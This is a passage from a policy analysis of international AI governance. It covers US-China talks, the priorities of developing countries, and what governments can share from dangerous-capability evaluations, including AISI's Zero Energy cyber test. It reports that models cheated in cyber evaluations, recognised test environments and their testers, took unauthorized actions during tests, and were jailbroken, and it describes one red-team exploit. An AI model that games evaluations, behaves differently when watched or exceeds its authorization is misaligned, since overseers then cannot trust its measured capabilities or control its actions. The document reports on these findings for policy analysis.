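Starting with easier topics can also leave the worst danger until last. Asia Society expects the US-China process to take at least one to two years, and to reach loss of control over AI only in the most optimistic scenario. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) instead urged the two governments to discuss the pace of frontier development in their September dialogue. But only the easier request, for an incident channel, succeeded.

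Sheehan admits that modest steps may not be enough, in which case governments "will need to adapt quickly". He does not say what would show that the steps had failed. Without such a test, supporters of starting with easier topics can always say that the process needs more time.

A deadline would help, but the AI summits show that a date alone is not enough. The risk thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul had a deadline, but delivering them was up to the next host, and the Paris statement left them out. A more reliable arrangement would assign the work to a body that outlasts the host's term, such as the scientific panel or the institutes' network, and state what happens if governments miss the deadline. For example, the UN co-chairs could announce that they will publish a draft on evaluation in May 2027 whether or not delegations agree, with the disputed passages marked. A government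 could still oppose the text, but it could not prevent publication by delaying.

Meetings between the presidents of the United States and China can serve as deadlines. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before the G20 summit in Miami, where they expect to meet again, according to The Straits Times. Frequent meetings push officials to produce results, but they also encourage announcements with little substance. The governments could make this less likely by writing down the steps in advance. For example, they might name their technical contacts before one meeting and compare methods on a harmless test before the next.

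Events could also trigger the next step. A dangerous test result is an obvious trigger, but it works only if the government that holds the result discloses it, and staging postpones this kind of disclosure. Governments could instead choose publicly visible events, such as a company's announcement that its model has crossed the company's own danger threshold, or an attack like the one on Hugging Face. They could agree to meet within 30 days of such an event and take up the next topic on the list, even if they had not finished the current one. A government could still attend and say nothing, but the others would know which step it had refused to take.

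## The case for putting development first or using other venues

Advocates of early inclusion and of staging disagree about timing, but both expect forums to take up evaluation and incidents eventually. Others doubt that forums should. Many developing countries want forums to begin with computing power, infrastructure and skills, because most of these countries do not build frontier models and cannot test them. The US government opposes global rules on AI at any stage, and some American critics of China see little use even in talks between the US and Chinese governments.

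### What developing countries want first

In Geneva, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" (Group of 77, 2026). The bloc proposed judging the UN Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, finance, technology and partnerships.

The argument starts from how few countries develop AI. According to the UN transcript, Costa Rica's minister Paula Bogantes Zamora told the safety session that in 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. She added that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, take no meaningful part in the main international discussions on AI governance. If a forum opened with frontier-model testing, a few delegations would speak from experience and the rest would mostly listen.

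Part of the case for putting capacity-building first is that safety rules need people to carry them out. In *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' transcript of the opening plenary, Lesotho's deputy prime minister says that countries without skills, institutions and technical expertise cannot regulate AI effectively. A government with no AI regulator can promise to report incidents, but it has nobody to detect them.

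Developing countries also have reason to fear that a security agenda will restrict them. Suppose American testers find that a model can help attackers break into networks, and Washington limits its use abroad. A hospital in Lusaka that relies on the model would lose it because of a test that Zambia had no part in and cannot check. The fear is realistic because President Trump had Anthropic block foreign nationals from its most advanced models in 2026. Participants in a July discussion that Brookings summarized said that many of the governments in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, want reassurance that they will keep their access to American models. They added that several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were harder to get or cost more.

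Another concern is who writes the rules. Bangladesh's delegate said in the safety session that standards should not be "developed by a few and applied to many". Attending in person can also be difficult. Geetha Raju of the Center for Responsible AI in India was due to speak in that session about incident reporting, but she could not get a visa at short notice and a colleague read her statement.

These arguments do not oppose safety rules. Bangladesh asked for binding legal obligations, and Brazil supported independent auditing. Eswatini's prime minister said that voluntary principles were not enough and called for auditable rules. According to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), governments stressed at a February 2026 meeting of diplomats that they did not want to choose between innovation and safety. The consultation in which governments ranked capacity-building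 first is consistent with this position.

Representatives of developing countries made a similar case at the New Delhi summit in February. Malaysia's minister Gobind Singh Deo described the immediate risks in Southeast Asia as online fraud, scams and deepfakes, Digital Watch reports. His government had used its 2025 chairmanship of ASEAN, the regional bloc, to set up an ASEAN AI Safety Network, so that work on AI risks would outlast the governments that began it. Sangbu Kim, a vice-president of the World Bank, worried that poorer countries often passively receive frontier systems built under different conditions and for different tolerances of risk. He wanted these countries to work with advanced economies and with companies whose red teams attack their own systems. Both men wanted help with safety, but not mainly with the dangers that frontier testers study.

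### How far testing counts as capacity-building

Supporters of security topics can reply that a country builds capacity when it learns to test models. Several developing countries and their advocates already make this argument, as Pakistan did in Geneva. The South Centre, a policy organization of developing countries, lists the ability to "test, evaluate and verify AI systems" among the gaps to close in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Zambia, speaking for a group of countries that promotes AI capacity-building, asked governments to share risk assessment tools and safety-testing data. eTrade for all reports that Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research studio in Goa, called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed AI divides.

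This reply only partly answers the complaint that most countries must accept assurances they cannot check, because trained testers still need access to a model. They can download an open-weight model and examine it without permission, but the developer of a closed model decides who may study it in depth. A new testing institute in Islamabad could start work on a Chinese open-weight model at once, but might wait a long time for full access to the best American models.

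Cost is another obstacle. The American testing center's budget is about $10 million a year, and few of the poorest countries would spend even that much on testing AI before paying for schools or clinics. A regional institute would be more realistic for them, and the ASEAN network could become one.

New institutes would also probably test for different things. Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League told the safety session that people from the global majority often made up less than 5% of the data in benchmarks once considered the gold standard. An institute in Lesotho would sensibly start by checking whether a model gives safe answers in Sesotho rather than whether it can help make a biological weapon. "Testing capacity" could therefore stay on a forum's agenda for years without leading to any discussion of dangerous capabilities.

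The reply does not help countries whose main problem is access. Africa attracted only 3% of global investment in data centers in 2024, according to Bogantes Zamora, and a testing institute would not change that. The argument is more useful as the basis of a bargain in which richer governments pay for testing institutes and developing countries support evaluation as a topic. The Geneva co-chairs allowed for such a bargain when they wrote that AI's promise depends on building "capacity, not access alone", as quoted by the UN Innovation Network.

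Larger developing countries may need less persuading. At an expert meeting held around the UN Dialogue, researchers presented a comparison of AI risk policies in eight jurisdictions, including India, Brazil and South Africa, and found common ground on evaluation before release and on incident reporting. India, Brazil and South Africa have more staff and money than Lesotho or Eswatini, yet one bloc statement covers all of them, as well as China, which builds frontier models.

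### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

At the Geneva session on AI divides, China's ambassador Jia Guide asked governments to focus on capacity-building and keep the UN as the main channel, according to *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). He also said countries have a right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides.

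Ten days later, on 16 July 2026, Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of other governments signed an agreement in Shanghai creating the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Chinese state media, including CGTN (2026) in June, present WAICO as an answer to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide. The 29 founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and 12 Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Eight more governments, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

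China has published very little about what the organization will do on safety. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives the organization's aim as the orderly development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction. This summary of the agreement mentions neither model testing nor incident reporting. When China proposed the organization, foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Those guidelines could cover evaluation, and 37 governments might then agree on test methods without the United States or Europe.

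For now this is only a possibility. Participants in the Brookings discussion said WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments. They also said it had few African members, but that slightly understates the number, since 13 of Africa's 54 countries had signed by the end of July. Not all of its members have chosen Beijing over Washington, either. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO three weeks later.

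The same participants thought China had done more for other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Open models suit countries that put development first, because local developers can adapt them without permission from a foreign company. The South Centre wants governments to promote open-source AI for this reason. But if testers later find that such a model can help someone make a weapon, its developer cannot recall the copies. A forum that discusses open models only as a development tool is unlikely to address that problem.

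### The American case for national arrangements

The US government objects to global AI rules themselves. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he acknowledged that superintelligence had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In Geneva in July, White House adviser Katie Strickland was less confrontational and spoke of deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty.

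The State Department gave a more political reason in September 2025, telling NBC News that Washington backs international approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" (*U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). A universal forum gives authoritarian governments a say in the rules, and some of them would like to slow American companies down. Washington can regulate most leading developers under its own law and revise its rules when the technology changes. A global body would need months to agree on a rule and perhaps years to correct a bad one.

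The strength of this argument depends on what the United States does at home. The executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government early access to their models but rules out mandatory licensing. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge. The American testing center has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But Brookings notes that the order does not mention testing, and it is unclear whether the early access will contribute to the center's work. Other governments would learn nothing from these arrangements unless Washington chose to tell them.

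Secrecy is another argument for smaller venues. The process for deciding which models the order covers is classified, and a forum of 193 governments, with companies and campaigners in the room, is a poor place for classified material. If each government had a 1% chance of leaking a document in a given year, independently of the others, the risk of a leak would be about 2% with two recipients, 10% with ten and 86% with 193. The 1% is invented, but the risk would grow with the number of recipients at any realistic rate.

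The risk of leaks is a good reason to keep test questions and details of security flaws out of a large forum. It hardly applies to a shared definition of an incident, a list of contacts or a blank reporting form, none of which would harm anyone if it leaked. Governments could agree on these in public and exchange sensitive details in a smaller group.

In practice, Washington has not kept to national arrangements. It agreed to an incident channel with China two months before Trump's remarks in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting, cited by EconoTimes, Trump called for cooperation on superintelligence, though the account describes no specific mechanism. The American objection to rules made by a wide membership leaves room for deals between governments.

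### The sceptics' case about Beijing

Some American critics of China extend the objection to bilateral talks. Kimmel, who rejects their conclusion, describes their argument that China has an incentive to concede very little and can use long talks to stall. Kimmel himself compares AI to nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind. If Beijing sees AI the same way, it will resist restraint and close inspection until it has caught up. An exchange of test results would also reveal more about American models, since they are more capable.

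The critics also doubt that the two governments mean the same thing by "safety". An agreement based on a phrase such as Xi's "secure and controllable" AI would let each government claim to comply while doing what it had already planned.

The most concrete part of the case is that China has broken earlier promises. When Xi visited Washington in 2015, China and the United States agreed not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets intended to give their companies an advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable. Critics add that China has been slow to honour other cyber and trade commitments, and that its companies have copied American models through distillation.

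Kimmel concedes that these are fair points and responds by separating the topics. Export controls can stay in the economic talks where officials already discuss them. The two governments will never agree on censorship, so Washington should develop countermeasures at home and promote American AI abroad. The remaining topics are dangers that would hurt both countries, and China has its own reasons to cooperate on those.

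The 2015 agreement supports a narrower lesson than the critics draw from it. It depended on "intent", and neither government trusted the other to judge that. A promise to call within 24 hours of a specified event is easier to check, because the other government knows whether it received a call. A government could still hide the event, and outsiders would be slow to notice if the damage stayed inside its borders.

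The argument about stalling also depends on talks delaying something the United States would otherwise do. It is strong if American officials put off penalties for distillation, or relax export controls, to keep the talks going. It is much weaker for limits on frontier models, because the Trump administration does not plan to impose any. A few meetings between technical experts would do the United States little harm, provided it conceded nothing in advance to get them.

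### Why incidents need a wider venue

An AI system that fails or escapes control may do damage in a country that belongs to none of the smaller groups. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who heads an association for safe and ethical AI, argued in New Delhi that governments must coordinate because the harms cross borders. A speaker from Concordia AI said in Geneva that a malfunction in one country could disrupt infrastructure, supply chains or public safety in another. If an American company's AI agent shut down a payment system in Kenya, Kenyan officials would not get a warning through a communication line between the US and China.

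Separate lines between governments are a clumsy way to fill this gap. Connecting every pair of UN members would take 18,528 lines. The United States and China are home to nearly all the leading developers, so connecting those two to each other and to every other member would cover most cases, but that would still take 383 lines. A shared list would need 193 contacts, one for each member.

Weather services show that nearly every country can take part in a routine technical exchange. Celeste Saulo, the head of the World Meteorological Organization, told the safety session that her field had exchanged data across borders for more than 150 years and that 193 countries now use this exchange. She said trust grew because anyone can check a forecast against what happened. Unlike weather data, however, an AI incident report can embarrass the government that shares it. The comparison therefore supports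 a wide network for basic warnings but not for full accounts of what went wrong.

Critics of wide forums have a stronger case when they argue that substantive agreements are reached elsewhere. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific matters, such as how to respond to incidents with open-weight models. One speaker said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like an orchestra's conductor. The two powers could work out a procedure between themselves, and the UN could help spread it to other countries.

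### The same agenda for different reasons

A chair who followed either position would plan much the same meeting, with sessions on adoption, skills and infrastructure and little or nothing on dangerous capabilities. The Geneva meeting largely went this way. The United States talked about adoption and growth, while China and the Group of 77 talked about capacity. El Salvador's vice-president told the plenary that his country had joined Pax Silica and signed an American-led statement on AI opportunity, which has 35 signatories. His government was also co-chairing the Dialogue and belongs to the bloc that wants the UN at the center of AI governance. The G20's Carolina Principles, which both the United States and China endorsed, rest on a similar overlap between the two positions.

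The governments agree on the programme but want different things from it.

| | Development first | Other venues |
|---|---|---|
| Why security topics should not lead | Few countries can test models or check the results | Global rules could slow AI, and secrets could leak |
| What the forum should produce | Finance, computing power and technology transfer | Faster adoption and few new rules |
| Role of the UN | Central | Limited |
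| What might win support for evaluation | Paid-for testing institutes and an equal say in standards | A small group of trusted governments |

The two concessions in the last row conflict. Money for testing institutes in Dhaka and Maseru would partly answer the developing countries' complaint, but more people would then handle sensitive results. A closed group of trusted governments would ease American worries about leaks, but it would confirm Pakistan's charge that a few states decide what counts as safe. Chairs have their own reason to leave evaluation off the agenda, since doing so lets them avoid this conflict.

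## What governments can share about dangerous capabilities

Test methods, thresholds of concern, results and model access carry different risks, so the number of governments that can safely discuss an evaluation depends on which part they discuss. People who call evaluation too sensitive for a large forum are often thinking of the results or model access, while those who want it on every agenda often mean the methods.

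| Layer | What a partner learns | What a rival or criminal could learn | Where governments could handle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | How to run a comparable test | How to prepare a model to pass; in full detail, dangerous knowledge | General methods in any forum, sensitive questions among a few institutes |
| Thresholds | When another government would start to worry | Which abilities that government watches, and how to stay just below the line | The UN, G7 or G20 |
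| Results | Which models are dangerous and how urgent defences are | Which model to steal or misuse, and how far ahead a competitor is | Headline results in public, details among trusted governments |
| Access | Whether its own tests confirm the result | The model's weak points, or the use of a model without safeguards | A developer and one or two governments, by agreement |

### What each layer gives away

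Governments can share some testing methods without helping attackers, such as a rule that testers should run every task at least ten times and report how much the results vary. AISI released its testing software, Inspect, to the public in April 2024 and added dozens of ready-made evaluations that November. Detailed questions about making a weapon are riskier to share because they can teach the skill they test. Even harmless questions become less useful once they are public, because models can memorize the answers.

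Capability thresholds are the easiest information for governments to discuss openly. OpenAI, for example, publishes its definition of a "Critical" cybersecurity capability. A model meets it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. This definition doesn't help a criminal carry out an attack, and governments could debate how many systems count as "many" in front of 193 delegations. Publishing a government's threshold might help a developer stop just short of it, but companies need to know the threshold to respect it. Ministers promised thresholds in Seoul and the next host dropped them, so the obstacle there was political.

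The danger of sharing test results depends on how detailed they are. By January 2026, AISI had evaluated 22 models, which it did not name, and found that testers could jailbreak every one, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. A bank can learn from that finding not to rely on any developer's safeguards, without a fraudster learning which model to choose. A table ranking the models by how easily they were jailbroken would help both the bank and the fraudster.

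Access is the most useful layer and the most sensitive, because criminals with the same access and skill as government testers could exploit any weaknesses they found. In July 2025, the American testing center, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's specialists used early access to understand the system, found two unknown vulnerabilities, and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI could then strengthen the product.

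A government with access today cannot count on keeping it, because the agreements are voluntary and Washington can intervene. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* noted in October 2026 that AISI had "once again" received major American models before release.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI's report of 1 December 2026 on two OpenAI models shows how the layers separate in practice. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with help from the American security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The testers told the models to gain administrator control of the research systems and gave them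 no further guidance.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the models found routes that the designers had not planted. With 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under those conditions is above roughly 74%.

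AISI made a good deal of this public:

- the number of runs and successes for the two Astra models
- the typical time and cost, which for GPT-6.2 Astra were 15.4 hours and $168
- the network's main defences and the attacker's goal
- the conditions that made the test easier than a real attack

The last item takes up much of the technical report, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models' cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and the software lacked the most recent security fixes. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, though it did not give them any passwords. AISI disclosed this error, which is the kind of detail another institute needs before it can trust the result.

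The versions of the models without safeguards were not released to the public. AISI also wrote that the models' abilities "likely exceed what we have shared in this blog", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both models completed the test, so it could show only a minimum level of ability. AISI's statement therefore does not necessarily mean that it held back a more alarming result.

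Another government that wanted to check the result or apply it at home would still need:

- access to the same versions of the models
- the simulated network, or a specification complete enough to rebuild it
- full records of the runs, to rule out cheating
- a test against an active security team
- a measure of how much the models help a human attacker

AISI and OpenAI could supply the first three in confidence, but not the last two, because AISI did not measure either in this exercise. Some information in this field that seems to be secret has never been produced. AISI plans to correct the starting error and add a second version that begins outside the network, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

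A hospital's technical staff can act on the published part without any of this. Based on the result, the NCSC told organizations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date and to fix flaws in exposed systems within hours. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

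Rivals and criminals learned that a general-purpose model can do this, and roughly what it costs. But foreign laboratories gained little from AISI's confirmation, because OpenAI had already announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and criminals cannot buy the version AISI tested. Publishing the headline result therefore seems to have been well worth the risk.

A better criticism is that the report came too late. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month, and the report came out on 1 December. A government that relied on the public report therefore received the warning about two weeks after the model's release. One confidential sentence on 13 November would have avoided this delay without disclosing anything about how the models succeeded.

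### Joint tests by the institutes' network

The network of AI safety institutes has run three joint exercises, which are the best evidence that governments can share methods. The first was a pilot in November 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model by Meta. Testers examined its general knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages. They found that seemingly small differences in how each laboratory set up a test could change the score.

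In the second exercise, in February 2025, the members tested how well two open-weight models followed safety rules in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the work, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea taking part. Safeguards worked better in some languages and against some kinds of harm than others, and human reviewers sometimes disagreed with the marks an AI model gave the answers.

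Test results may disagree because a model's safeguard is weak in Telugu, which is a finding about the model, or because the question was poorly translated, which is a measurement error. A shared method is worth having partly because it lets testers distinguish between these causes.

The third exercise, in July 2025, moved closer to dangerous capabilities. It covered AI agents, and the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists its subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The members wanted to improve their testing practices, not to rank the models. They could discuss a failed run openly because no company's reputation depended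 on it.

The United States is not on the published lists of participants for the second and third exercises, although Japan AISI counts ten countries in all. The American center has instead worked closely with Britain. The two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024, using access that the companies granted to both. Two close allies can evidently share all four layers, but this is little evidence that ten members can, let alone 193.

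None of the three exercises tested whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The members have agreed on methods for sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity, but they have not shown that they would exchange the most dangerous test questions.

The members are the government specialists with the most experience of joint testing. In February 2026 they announced that they agreed on several principles of evaluation, including clear objectives, transparency and reproducibility, which means that another laboratory should be able to repeat a test. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reports that they had not yet agreed on what information to share.

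### China's own assessments

China is outside the network but has its own testing programmes. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, launched its first batch of AI assessments for 2026 and invited Chinese companies to register. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, calls them "safety/security" assessments. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both ideas.

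This is shared evaluation among companies in one country. If CAICT applies the same assessment to several developers, it can compare their models, which separate company reports do not allow. Foreign governments learn only what CAICT chooses to publish. The double meaning of *anquan* would also complicate any exchange, because a high score might reflect resistance to hackers, refusal to give dangerous advice, or obedience to content rules. A foreign tester would need to see the individual questions, or at least their categories, to know which.

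A second Chinese programme is closer to the subject of Zero Energy. On 18 May 2026 China's national computer emergency response team announced an initiative on AI cybersecurity testing under the guidance of several government agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026). The team usually responds to network attacks, so it might be a more natural partner for Britain's NCSC than a university would be.

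Foreign specialists have more contact with CnAISDA, the Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes. Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) describes a dialogue on evaluation, standards and cooperation that CnAISDA organized in Shanghai on 18 July 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that Beijing backs CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. If so, Chinese institutions have a reason to accept an invitation to compare methods, although the same motive could produce meetings without much testing.

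Published results already reach Chinese experts without any agreement. In August, Britain's AISI reported that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorized actions during its cyber tests. That same month, Dong (2026), who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, opened *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an essay on the difficulty of controlling capable systems, with those findings. Two governments that have read the same public report can discuss it at their first meeting, before either discloses any secrets.

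### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, without needing their developers' consent. It also examined things other than dangerous capabilities. For example, it counted Kimi K2 Thinking's downloads and found that the model was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

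Some of this work served American commercial policy. When CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them "adversary AI" and said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. The measurements may still be sound, but a Chinese official who sees test scores used to promote American AI will hesitate to help Americans run more tests.

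The evaluation of Kimi K3 in July 2026 was a better example of how governments can cooperate, at least between allies. CAISI and AISI tested the model together and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability but did better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI describes as having been the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. Both findings matter to any government whose networks criminals might attack using open-weight models, and CAISI and AISI did not need the cooperation of Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, to reach them.

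A former State Department official argues in Just Security that Western governments should do much more to assess Chinese models and publish the results. He says that Chinese developers, unlike American ones, neither test their models rigorously nor publish extensive documentation, and that until 2026 AISI's published assessments covered only American systems. He also recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then "languish[ed] internally". The model was foreign, so the US government had no developer's trust to protect, but it still did not release the results promptly. Governments evidently hold results back for reasons other than the danger of publishing them.

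Testing without consent cannot fully replace an agreement. Chinese testers cannot download GPT-6.2 Astra, so the US government can learn more about Chinese models this way than the Chinese government can learn about American ones. An institute that tests a downloaded copy also cannot study the monitoring that the developer runs on its own servers. Publishing a specific weakness is riskier for open-weight models, because the developer cannot repair copies that people already have. Governments therefore have the strongest reason to keep details of weaknesses among themselves when a model is open-weight, although the case for sharing headline results is also strongest for these models.

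### Sharing methods while results stay private

Governments usually compromise by sharing testing methods but not results. This approach appeals to governments that distrust one another, and the American and Chinese plan to exchange testing practices appears to be based on it. The joint exercises and AISI's release of Inspect also support it. A country that learns a good method can test the models its own hospitals and banks use without asking anyone else for results.

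The compromise has a practical weakness because a method includes more than a description of the task. AISI has found that giving an AI agent more computing power changes its measured capability and even how fast the frontier seems to advance. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. In April, AISI stopped some runs of older models on an easier simulated network at 10 million tokens. If a partner had copied Zero Energy with that lower limit, it would probably have recorded only failures. Assuming cost is proportional to tokens, even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50, used more than 20 million. Partners therefore need to share the task, the token budget, the tools and the number of attempts.

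A more serious objection is that sharing test methods does not warn anyone about what a particular model can do. Suppose Kenya's institute learns exactly how AISI tests a model but has no access to the version without safeguards. The institute would still not know that the model can take over a company network. A single test result from AISI would be far more useful to it than a full description of the methods.

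The compromise also gets the risks partly backwards. The main result of Zero Energy helped defenders and was of little use to criminals, whereas a complete biological test could be dangerous even if no model had taken it. A sensible rule would separate general from detailed information in every layer. Governments could share the general method, the threshold and whether a named model crossed it, and withhold the hazardous questions, the successful attacks and the model itself.

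A one-word result such as "crossed" also has drawbacks. It leaves out how confident the testers were and how the model behaved, and a government could announce it for political effect. The receiving government would need some way to check at least a sample of the results. Software may eventually help. According to NIST, CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined. OpenMined is a non-profit that develops tools for analysing private data without seeing it. Such tools might let one institute run secret questions on another country's secret model and receive only the score. Until they work on frontier models, partners will have to rely on each other's honesty or on access to the models.

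### Tests that a model may recognize

Governments gain little from exchanging results that they cannot compare. Chance alone can make two careful institutes seem to disagree. In April, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on AISI's easier network. If its true success rate was 30% and two institutes each made ten attempts, their success counts would differ by two or more almost half the time.

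Headline findings can also conflict because the institutes measured different things. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on a range of benchmarks. AISI compared it and GLM-5.2 with closed models on cyber tasks alone and found a gap of four to seven months. Both estimates may be right, but a delegate who saw only the two numbers could think the institutes disagreed. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have complained about the lack of common standards between the British and American institutes, and the companies are right about this.

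A model that recognizes a test creates a harder problem, since it may behave differently from one laboratory to the next. In April 2026, AISI showed that an open-source agent in a sealed test environment with some countermeasures could still identify AISI by name, infer the identity of one of its human operators, and piece together a timeline of some of the institute's research. If an agent can tell a British test from a Japanese one, the two institutes' results may reflect how it reacts to each institute as well as what it can do.

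Recognition mainly casts doubt on low scores, but a high score can also mislead if the model cheated. Testers can check the records for cheating, and they need to because AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If the records show no cheating, another government could interpret the two Astra models' successes on Zero Energy much as Britain would. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence of its limits.

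Even the testers may not know what a model believed. In the August case that Dong cited, AISI ran one cyber task 122 times and found unauthorized behaviour in ten runs. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that the institute could not say whether the agents realized they were acting in the real world.

Publishing a full description of a test environment makes this problem somewhat worse, because the text can end up in the training data of later models, which may then recognize the environment. Institutes could reduce the risk by publishing a test's design only after they retire it and by keeping some current versions private. Other governments would wait longer for the details but could still learn the results immediately.

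### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The disagreement about what is safe to share is largely empirical, and governments could test it. Before releasing a method, an institute could give the proposed document to one group of specialists, withhold it from a similar group, and have both attempt a safe substitute for the harmful task. If the first group did no better, it would be hard to argue that the document gives away a capability. If it did much better, supporters of openness should accept that the document should be shared with only a small group.

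A comparison across countries would show whether private results can still be useful. CAISI, AISI and a Chinese institute could each test the same two open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, on a subject such as fraud. Each institute would record whether each model crossed an agreed threshold before seeing the others' answers. Because the models are open-weight, the institutes would need no confidential access. Matching answers on several models would support exchanging one-word results. If the answers differed, the institutes would have to share records of the runs to find out why, and the compromise of sharing only methods would look much weaker.

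They could repeat the comparison after disguising the test environment. A large change in scores would mean that the models were responding to the setting, so governments should not yet treat a partner's low score as reassuring.

Past disclosures also provide evidence. AISI has published evaluation material since 2024, and agencies such as the NCSC investigate real attacks. They could count the cases in which attackers used a published test or result, and those in which a defender fixed a weakness because of one. The attacker cases are harder to count because agencies rarely disclose how an attacker learned a method. An independent reviewer with access to classified cases could count both and publish only the totals.

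## What counts as an incident and who is told

Governments that agree to warn one another about AI incidents still have to decide which events qualify, how quickly a warning must go out and who should receive it. Existing schemes answer these questions very differently. At the December 2025 expert session in London, part of a series called the Athens Roundtable, participants traced the differences to three choices, according to The Future Society:

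- whether to count only proven harm, or also near misses and hazards
- whether to count only accidents and malfunctions, or also deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended, such as a deepfake made for fraud
- whether to count only single events, or also gradual effects such as mass job losses from automation

If one country reports every near miss and its rival reports only deaths, the more open country will appear to have the more dangerous AI industry. A government therefore has reason to prefer a narrow definition of an incident unless other governments accept the same broad one.

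### The main schemes

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights, property or the environment. The OECD calls a circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, also includes alleged near misses.

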